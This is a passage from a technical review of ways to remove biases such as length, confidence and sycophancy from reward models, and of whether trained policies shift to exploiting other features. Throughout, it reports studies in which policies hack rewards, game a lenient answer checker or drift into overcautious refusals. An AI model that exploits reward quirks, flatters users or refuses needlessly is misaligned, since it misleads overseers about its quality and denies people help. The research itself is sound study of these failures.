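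For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the benchmark's 157 training pairs mixed with ordinary preference pairs. The better of two mixtures gained only 7.3 points on the targeted categories but scored slightly higher than HARVE on the others (82.1% versus 80.9%). Fine-tuning might have done better with more training, since these runs made fewer than 180 updates and kept the reward head frozen.

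GPT-5-mini's style in the hacked answers may also have inflated HARVE's gains. The direction from good to hacked answers could include that style, and penalising it would help on every legal category. On LLMBar pairs from another source, the edits raised average accuracy by 5.7 points for off-topic answers but lowered it by 1.1 points for polished, flawed ones, which are probably the closest to ordinary rater quirks. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite good answers without adding a flaw would show how much of the direction is due to style alone.

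Liu and colleagues also split each direction into a style component, which they estimated by comparing long and short good answers, and a remainder. Removing only the style component lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction gave the 16.7-point gain. They conclude that reward hacking comes from interacting directions. But a linear head adds up contributions, so accuracy can jump without any interaction. For example, a hacked answer might gain 2 points from style and 2 from the remainder and lose 1 for its error, which puts it ahead by 3. Each component's contribution is fixed, so removing either one leaves the hacked answer ahead by 1, and it loses, by 1 point, only when both are removed.

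HARVE's evaluation stops at the reward model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train or select a policy with the edited scores.

### BiasReducer: a stored edit for each attribute

HARVE requires a developer to know the flaw in advance and collect examples of it. A fixed edit can also backfire on new data, as the length edit by Fein and colleagues did for the AllenAI model on RewardBench 2. BiasReducer, developed by some of the same researchers as HARVE, instead stores several edits and chooses among them for each dataset.

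Liu and colleagues start with seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They train a sparse encoder on the differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses in about 54,000 Skywork pairs. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, this encoder reserves a coordinate for each attribute. They train each coordinate to track its attribute using measurements of the text, such as the difference in word count. For most attributes, they also use controlled rewrites to train which direction along the coordinate means more of the attribute. An eighth coordinate absorbs side effects that all the rewrites share, which *RATE* cancels by rewriting twice.

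To build the edit for an attribute, they compute the covariance C between the hidden state h and the attribute's coordinate over individual responses. They scale C to length 1 and remove it from the reward head as in the earlier single-direction edits, with strength λ. At λ = 1, the edited score has zero covariance with the coordinate on the training responses. C can include related features such as completeness, so the edit, like the length corrections, can remove credit that a response deserves. Including these features may also be why these directions worked so much better than the ones from the decoder.

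For each attribute, the method tries 12 values of λ from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. This rule doesn't measure bias. If raters share a quirk, removing it lowers accuracy on their labels, so the rule will tend to leave the quirk in place.

For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes once by how strongly the original score varies with each coordinate and again by how much each stored edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies either the top edit or a combination of up to four. This requires the new responses but not human preference labels. A sample of 100 pairs led to the same top choice as the full set in 89% of trials.

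The table gives average accuracy over five reward models, as percentages. RRM is an existing method that fine-tunes on artificial preference pairs.

| Method | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuning with RRM | 56.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuning on attribute rewrites | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
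| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

The combined edits gained 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting, so a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. Neither this test nor RM-Bench Hard can reveal overcorrection, because both contain only pairs where the plainer response should win. The 2-point limit gives some protection against it, since the held-out pairs include cases where the longer response won. On JudgeBiasBench, the method selected edits separately for each of seven kinds of bias, which is easier than correcting a mixture of them.

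### Do the coordinates mean what their names suggest?

Several ablations suggest that BiasReducer's gains don't depend much on having the right attribute. When Liu and colleagues left out the text measurements during training, the average correlation between a coordinate and its attribute fell from 0.55 to 0.17. The combined edits still gained 7.1 points on RM-Bench Hard and 13.7 on Arena-StyleConflict, but only 2.8 on JudgeBiasBench. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, with each attribute matched to a coordinate after training, gained 5.0, 7.4 and 1.1 points on the same three benchmarks.

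The sycophancy coordinate's label is especially doubtful, because the coordinate probably captures something broader than agreement with the user, such as eagerness or polish. For Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, it ranked first on RM-Bench Hard, a test of style. Applying the sycophancy edit to every dataset raised GRM Llama 8B's accuracy by about 11 points on both RM-Bench Hard and Arena-StyleConflict, more than the single edit that BiasReducer chose.

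Choosing an edit for each dataset and tuning its strength, λ, both helped on two of the three benchmarks, but not on RM-Bench Hard. Single edits chosen for each dataset gained 6.2 points on RM-Bench Hard and 15.7 and 6.0 on the other two. Using the edit that did best on the original preference data for every dataset gained 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points, in the same order. Setting λ to 1 for every attribute gained 7.7, 12.6 and 4.1.

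Computing C from the differences between paired responses, instead of from individual responses, nearly eliminated the gains on Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench. This is puzzling because preference accuracy depends only on differences within pairs, so one might expect computing C from them to work better.

### BiasReducer with a policy

Liu and colleagues also used the edited score for selecting responses and for training, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. They tested only RM-Mistral, the reward model with the largest gains on two of the three benchmarks. In best-of-256 selection, the combined edits shortened the average response from 265 to 228 words for Qwen3 4B and from 267 to 225 for Llama 3.2 3B, with almost no change in judged quality.

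They then trained both policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The table gives results on 100 new prompts. Quality is on a scale of 1 to 10, and the next two columns give the percentage of responses that Claude judged needlessly wordy or sycophantic.

| Policy and reward | Quality | Wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
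| Qwen3 4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B, original score | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B, edited score | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original score | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, edited score | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The effect on wordiness is fairly convincing because it appears in both policies and agrees with the word counts. The sycophancy counts, 8 responses against 4 for Qwen and 11 against 3 for Llama, are too small to establish much. Claude also judged whether responses were more confident than their evidence allowed, but the results don't include those judgments.

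### CIRM: holding neurons at their medians

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit neurons throughout the network in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Their method, CIRM, targets five features that a program can measure: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt. They compute the rank correlation between each feature and each neuron's activation at the last token on 500 comparisons from RewardBench. For each feature, they take the neurons with the k highest and k lowest correlations, and fix their activations at the median values from the same data whenever the model scores a response. An automated search over 100 settings chose k for each feature, which selected about 21,500 neurons in GRM Gemma 2B (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%).

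Shinoda and colleagues justify this with an idea from causal inference. A drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. Its controlled direct effect is the effect it would have if everyone's blood pressure were held at one value. Here the response x plays the part of the drug, the score is the outcome, and the activations m of the chosen neurons play the part of blood pressure. An ordinary reward model compares two responses by their total effect,

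r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)),

whereas CIRM fixes the neurons at m* for both:

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*).

Suppose a long answer gets 3 points from the chosen neurons and 2 from the rest of the network, while a short answer gets 1 and 3. The long answer wins 5 to 4. If the chosen neurons are set to their median activations, which are worth 2 points, the short answer wins 5 to 4.

Estimating a controlled direct effect in medicine takes strong assumptions, because nobody can set a patient's blood pressure directly. A researcher can set a network's neurons directly, so CIRM does compute a controlled direct effect. That effect is the whole response's influence on the score through every route that avoids those neurons. Computing it corrects the bias only if the neurons carry the bias and little else, and if the bias has no other route to the score.

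Correlation can't establish either condition, and neither can a probe's accuracy. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) gives a cautionary example from work on social bias in language models, where researchers pick attention heads by a similar kind of score. In one model, the heads' scores for unfair answers had a correlation of −0.95 with their scores for length, which suggested that the heads were tracking length. Alam then asked the same questions with prompts that called for short or long answers. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' score. Removing the heads didn't reduce the rate of unfair answers for any set that Alam tested. Shinoda and colleagues do intervene on their neurons, but they don't report a comparison with random neurons from the same layers.

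### Does CIRM reduce length bias?

The table compares CIRM with two of the earlier length corrections, the fixed penalty and Huang and colleagues' regression. The first two columns of figures split RewardBench by whether the better response is shorter or longer. In RM-Bench's Easy pairs, the better response has the more elaborate style. All figures are percent accuracy.

| Model and correction | Shorter is better | Longer is better | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard |
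|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 77.93 | 95.14 | 88.43 | 49.82 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 85.12 | 93.45 | 82.39 | 59.55 |
| FsfairX, regression | 85.95 | 93.45 | 59.64 | 80.07 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 78.02 | 95.25 | 88.95 | 49.04 |
| GRM Gemma, none | 89.34 | 89.94 | 86.68 | 45.68 |
| GRM Gemma, fixed penalty | 90.99 | 88.14 | 84.00 | 51.25 |
| GRM Gemma, regression | 88.35 | 90.62 | 69.52 | 66.96 |
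| GRM Gemma, CIRM | 89.42 | 90.17 | 86.18 | 47.59 |

CIRM improves FsfairX by roughly one correct choice in 1,200 pairs where the shorter response is better. Shinoda and colleagues reply that the simpler corrections lose accuracy on pairs where the longer response is better, while CIRM doesn't. This defence is weak on RewardBench, where regression lowered FsfairX's accuracy by 1.7 points on those pairs but raised it by 8.0 points on the others. Overall accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.1% with regression, compared with 86.8% for CIRM.

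The defence is much stronger on RM-Bench, where regression gained 30 points on the Hard pairs and lost 29 on the Easy ones. Regression seems to have replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. HARVE and BiasReducer report only Hard pairs from RM-Bench, so their gains could come partly from the same overcorrection. But CIRM avoids the trade-off for FsfairX mainly because it changes very little. The edit to GRM Gemma has more effect, gaining 1.9 points on Hard pairs and losing 0.5 on Easy ones.

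Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to label training data. For each of 60,000 prompts, they took the highest-scoring of five responses as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on these pairs with direct preference optimization. When GRM Gemma labeled the data, CIRM reduced the share of pairs with a longer preferred response from 54.9% to 51.7%. For FsfairX, the share hardly changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%.

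The next table gives the trained policies' win rates on AlpacaEval against a version of GPT-4, with the length-adjusted rate first and the ordinary rate second.

| Correction | Llama, GRM Gemma | Llama, FsfairX | Gemma, GRM Gemma | Gemma, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 / 47.5 | 37.8 / 49.7 | 58.8 / 57.2 | 55.3 / 58.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 44.5 / 40.2 | 44.0 / 46.9 | 61.5 / 50.0 | 61.0 / 54.6 |
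| Regression | 39.8 / 47.6 | 43.1 / 47.1 | 59.9 / 55.6 | 60.6 / 51.3 |
| CIRM | 41.9 / 50.1 | 39.5 / 51.2 | 59.2 / 56.6 | 57.8 / 60.5 |

Among the three corrections, the fixed penalty always has the best length-adjusted rate and CIRM always has the best ordinary rate. The ordinary rate is a poor guide here because the judge may score longer answers higher, so a correction that works could lower it. But the penalties can shorten answers too much. With GRM Gemma as the labeller, the fixed penalty made the Gemma policy's answers shorter than before training.

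Shinoda and colleagues also point out that policies trained with the edited small reward models perform about as well as those trained with a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model. The large model's labels gave length-adjusted rates of 40.6% for Llama and 59.0% for Gemma, but GRM Gemma came close to the Gemma figure without editing. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, CIRM improved three of the four policies, by 1 point at most.

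The gains with FsfairX are hard to attribute to less biased labels, since the labels were no less biased. Some of the differences may be variation between training runs. Leaving the 100 exclamation-mark neurons out of the FsfairX edit lowered Llama's length-adjusted rate from 39.5% to 37.1%, below the rate with no edit. Leaving out the 1,000 length neurons had the same effect. Repeated training runs would show whether a 2-point difference is larger than the variation between runs.

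### Early neurons, one direction or a subspace

In both models that Shinoda and colleagues edited, the neurons most correlated with the five features are mostly in the early layers, except those for word overlap with the prompt in FsfairX. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using sparse autoencoders. They compared 500 responses with and without Markdown formatting and looked for features that were reliably more active in the formatted version. Most were in layers 1 to 3, but they searched only layers 0 to 9 because their autoencoders, trained on the underlying language model, reconstructed the reward models' later layers poorly.

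These patterns show where a network detects formatting, which any language model probably does early, but not where formatting turns into a preference. Sun and colleagues got better evidence by switching off ten of the features, which raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, so the early layers do seem to matter. CIRM may have done less for FsfairX because it selects neurons by their activity at the last token, whereas *SteerRM* edits nearly every token. Even with the last token's early neurons held fixed, bold type in the middle of a response could still influence that token through attention in later layers.

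HARVE and BiasReducer can't show where a bias begins, because they edit only the final step. On FsfairX, the one model that both HARVE and CIRM edited, HARVE raised the RM-Bench Hard score by 3.9 points and CIRM lowered it by 0.8. This is consistent with a bias that starts in early layers, spreads through many routes, and is easier to block at the reward head's input.

HARVE's results also don't show whether a bias occupies one direction or several. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as a multidimensional subspace, but Pw is a single vector, so subtracting αPw from the head is the same edit as removing one direction, the unit vector along Pw, with strength α. The several directions help find that vector. Each came from a different kind of flaw, so it isn't surprising that they differ. A single quirk such as hedge stripping may still need only one.

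## Whether a removed bias stays removed under optimisation

Researchers have tested most of these corrections on fixed sets of responses, but a policy trained on the corrected score writes new responses, and training pushes it towards whatever still scores highly. If the score no longer rewards length but still rewards confidence, the policy may become more confident than it would have without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for cases where suppressing one spurious feature shifts optimisation pressure onto another. They cite a precedent in which training an image classifier to ignore one shortcut made it rely more on another.

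### Removing length on paper

Lamparth and colleagues start with an audit set, the fixed collection of prompts and responses on which a developer measures a bias. Let φ be a list of measurable features, such as length and confidence, and let r be the reward model's score. The linear reliance of the score on the features is

g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr],

where E is the average over the audit set. These are the coefficients from a linear regression of the score on the features. To correct for the first feature, the developer subtracts its contribution:

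r′ = r − g₁φ₁.

Repeating the regression on the same audit set then gives a coefficient of exactly zero for the first feature, length, and leaves the others unchanged. A test for length reliance on that set will therefore always pass, regardless of how the correction performs on other data.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how optimising against the corrected score affects a policy. Suppose the features are length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The reward model adds one point per standard deviation of each, but the designers care only about accuracy. In the reference policy's responses, long answers tend to hedge, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Long answers are also slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.3), and confidence is uncorrelated with accuracy.

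If the features follow a normal distribution and β is 1, rewarding confidence raises the optimal policy's average confidence by 1, and rewarding length lowers it by 0.5, so with the original score it ends up at 0.5. The table gives all the averages.

| Score | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Length removed | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing the length bonus doubles average confidence, although the reward model gives no more points for confidence than before. The bonus had partly offset the reward for confidence by favouring long, hedged answers.

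Accuracy falls too, because the length bonus had also favoured more accurate answers. In this linear model, the change in accuracy depends only on the correlation between length and accuracy, so it would be the same if confidence had not risen.

### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimised on the corrected score with the policy optimised on the original one. They check whether the two policies differ in average true reward or in the average of any spurious feature other than the targeted one. The table applies this classification to the example. Only the correlations in the reference policy's responses vary between rows.

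| Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Substitution, neutral |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution, harmful |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The labels are a little misleading, because any change in an untargeted feature counts, even an improvement. In the version Lamparth and colleagues use for their proof, the two spurious features are positively correlated, so removing the first also reduces the second. Most designers would welcome that, but it still counts as substitution or contaminated success under the taxonomy. "Harmful substitution" also doesn't mean the substitution caused the harm, as the example shows.

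Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried useful information. A developer can tell which by trying weaker corrections. If one of them improves on the original score, the full correction was too strong. In the table's overcorrection row, every partial correction lowers accuracy in proportion to its strength, so no weaker version can improve on the original score.

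The last category, sensitivity to the audit set, covers corrections whose outcome depends on which responses the developer used to measure the bias. Suppose extra words lower the score among very short answers and raise it among longer ones. In one case Lamparth and colleagues work out, an audit set of average-length answers gives a length coefficient of 1, and the correction removes a bonus for length. If the audit answers are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the coefficient is −1.4, and the correction adds a bonus. With the same reward model and reference policy, the first correction lowers the true reward and the second raises it.

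### What a fixed test set can't show

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves, as its main theorem, that no statistic computed on the audit set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof constructs four reference policies much like those in the table. All four cases have the same reward model, correction, audit set and true reward, so every audit statistic is the same. The outcomes still differ. The result applies to ranking accuracy, win rates between fixed responses and correlations with length, and therefore to RewardBench, RM-Bench and the headline accuracy of RewardBench 2.

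Whether a removed bias stays removed under optimisation depends on which features occur together in the responses that the policy is likely to write. Knowing the true reward of every audit response would show a developer exactly how badly the corrected score misjudges those responses, but it wouldn't help predict whether the bias will return. For example, length might be unrelated to accuracy in the audit set, while the policy's long answers are more accurate than its short ones.

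The theorem assumes that training reaches the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, and that the audit responses don't come from the reference policy. If the responses do come from the reference policy and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate what the optimised policy will do by weighting each response by e^(r/β). That estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few of them.

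The result also shows only that some indistinguishable cases exist, so audit scores can still be informative on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 with results under PPO. Audit and policy results can also move in opposite directions. Shinoda and colleagues found that their edit for paragraph breaks lowered accuracy on the benchmark pairs it was meant to help, but seemed to improve the trained policies.

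Benchmarks based on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores, which affect the optimal policy in the same way as a change in β. A correction can increase the spread of the scores if the feature it removes had been offsetting others. In one of the paper's examples, removing a feature raises the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41.

A matching theorem says that a developer can always identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and every spurious feature on the responses of both optimised policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements are what define the outcomes. The conditions are harder to meet:

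- The developer needs a measure of true reward and a complete list of spurious features.
- Each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed, which fails for counts such as exclamation marks because a very short answer can't contain many.
- The scores and features must be bounded, and no feature may duplicate another.

If the list of features is incomplete, a developer can conclude only that no substitution occurred among the features measured. Comparing averages also misses changes that leave the average unchanged, such as a policy becoming overconfident on half its answers and underconfident on the rest.

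### A length penalty in training

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response, and trained four policies at each setting with different random seeds. They tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and on TriviaQA, where the policy wrote its own answer and stated how likely that answer was to be right. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals for some of them. The AUC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

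| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53 to 58) | 52% (47 to 57) | 41% (29 to 52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78 to 82) | 82% (80 to 83) | 84% (82 to 85) |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

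With the 8-point penalty, the policies wrote shorter responses, expressed more confidence and got far more trivia questions wrong. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. Sycophancy, measured as how often a policy abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it, showed no clear trend.

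Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They attribute it to reward models treating confidence as a sign of quality and penalising hedging, and to a length penalty removing hedges. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the score depended more on confidence in the new policies' responses. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from a fall in accuracy. The main effect was therefore lower accuracy, and the experiment doesn't establish that a shift towards confidence caused it.

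The size of the penalty also matters. Without it, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens. The 4-point penalty brought them back to about their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from noise. The clear harm appeared at 8 points, where responses were shorter than before training. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that four seeds were too few to detect an effect at 4 points. But the 8-point penalty may have more than cancelled a preference for length, which would make the experiment closer to a test of rewarding brevity.

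It is also a single experiment with a small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The penalty changed the reward model's output but not its internal activations, so the result may not carry over to edits like null-space projection. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work that gives some support. In it, Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty to three other language models and found that the models still exploited the reward late in training, this time with overcautious refusals. They gave examples of the refusals but didn't compare their frequency with and without the penalty.

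### Corrections that pass on average and fail within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-64 selection. One was the regression Huang and colleagues fit to scores and lengths, which lowered the average absolute correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses were pooled. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the table gives the average correlation within prompts before and after the correction. It also gives the length-adjusted win rate of the corrected model's selections against the original's, and the accuracy of the selected answers on GSM8K.

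| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | Win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
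| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

In the four newer models, the correction created or strengthened a preference for short answers on AlpacaEval and for long ones on GSM8K. This is likely because the regression also reflects differences between prompts. Harder maths problems, for example, probably get longer answers and lower scores. The regression would then attribute the lower scores to length, and the correction would favour longer answers to every problem.

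The harm was mostly small. The win rates were all within 2 points of 50%, and the only large loss was the AllenAI model's 3.6-point drop on GSM8K. Asking a model for longer or shorter answers can still move its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by several points. The experiment tracked no features besides length, so its results can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

The other correction, the projection by Fein and colleagues, did better within prompts. But it had an advantage in this test because its direction came from long and short answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and Fein also co-wrote both papers, so they were comparing their own method with a competitor's.

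### Length and sycophancy

A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy if sycophantic answers tend to be shorter. Among the Reddit replies from eight language models, those that endorsed the person were shorter. But this result depends on how one measures sycophancy. The same models gave a separate one-word verdict on whether the person was at fault, and excusing the person in that verdict had no reliable association with reply length (estimated difference −15 characters, 95% interval −30.3 to 0.3). The two measures agreed on 72% of replies.

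Lamparth and colleagues reasonably put more weight on the first measure, because it describes the reply whose length they measured. But the association is observational, and a policy trained with a length penalty could shorten its replies without endorsing the user. In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy didn't clearly increase.

### What thirty papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning, including ODIN, FiMi-RM, ALBM and the causal reward models trained with the MMD penalty. None of the papers reports enough to show that a correction worked without moving the bias elsewhere.

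In five of the papers, the policy got worse in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of them comes from the best-of-64 tests above. In one of the other three, by Singhal and colleagues, the policy trained on length-balanced data won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary policy on the dataset with synthetic labels. Balancing had hardly changed the correlation between length and score on that dataset, so overcorrection is unlikely to explain the loss. In another paper, which tested direct preference optimization with an added length penalty, the win rate on summaries of Reddit posts fell from about 56% to 45% at one setting.

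Twelve more papers report better policies but don't measure enough other features. Three of these track length, and one of those also tracks refusals, but no paper in the survey measures the policy's confidence. The remaining 13 don't isolate the effect of the correction on a policy's true reward. One of them reweighted the training pairs to improve a reward model's results on RM-Bench, and accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 points. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs that preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. A fixed benchmark revealed this problem, so audit sets can catch side effects when they happen to cover the right feature.

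The survey doesn't show that these corrections fail, and many may have worked. The standard is demanding because it requires listing the spurious features and measuring each one after optimisation.

### What a sufficient check would measure

A developer would start by optimising the same reference policy twice, once on the original score and once on the corrected one. Best-of-N or a short training run is enough for a first test. They would then compare the two sets of responses on true quality and on features that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, and repeating the test with a second reference policy from a different model family. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker corrections.

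Among the studies of editing methods, Liu and colleagues' work on BiasReducer comes closest to testing whether a removed bias stays removed under optimisation. They checked trained policies for more than quality, but gave no results for confidence.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes policies trained on the score of a frozen critic, a network that rates responses, with different strengths of correction for the critic's length bias. With no correction, responses became 35% shorter during training, and with the full correction they became 34% longer. Two intermediate strengths gave changes of −4% and +13%. Even after the full correction, the score still correlated with length, at −0.26 among correct responses and +0.22 among incorrect ones. Adjusting the strength therefore changed the direction in which the policy exploited length, and the researchers attribute neither direction to more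 correct answers.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports an unexpected side effect in runs that included a length-based reward term. In two of three runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the policy stopped putting its final answers in the required box. The default answer checker still scored it highly, but a stricter one measured its accuracy at 16.5% and 7.7%. Training on the stricter checker removed the problem without lowering accuracy. These rewards came from automatic checks rather than a model of raters' preferences, but a developer who relied on the default checker would have missed the change.

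*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured a reward's accuracy throughout training. For each of the 25,600 answers that a small Qwen policy produced in a run, it compared the reward with whether the answer was correct. The gap between the two stayed flat as the policy changed, and the reward didn't rise as responses grew longer. The policy's own answers during training are the right ones to test a reward on, but this test covers few features and needs an answer key, which open-ended questions don't have.

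A bias that remains in a score may not affect the policy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted four biases in a reward, one at a time, and trained a policy with each bias on two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. It exploited preferences for certain words and for self-praise on both datasets, a preference for tone on only one, and a preference for formatting on only the other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that the effect of a rater quirk on a policy has to be measured, because it depends on how the reward varies across all the responses the policy could write.

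In the same experiment, some of the policies that had learned to exploit a bias lost little on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model. The researchers suspect that the judge gave high scores to the same features as the biased reward did. A developer who used such a judge to check a correction could think it had worked when one bias had only replaced another, even when testing the policy's own responses.
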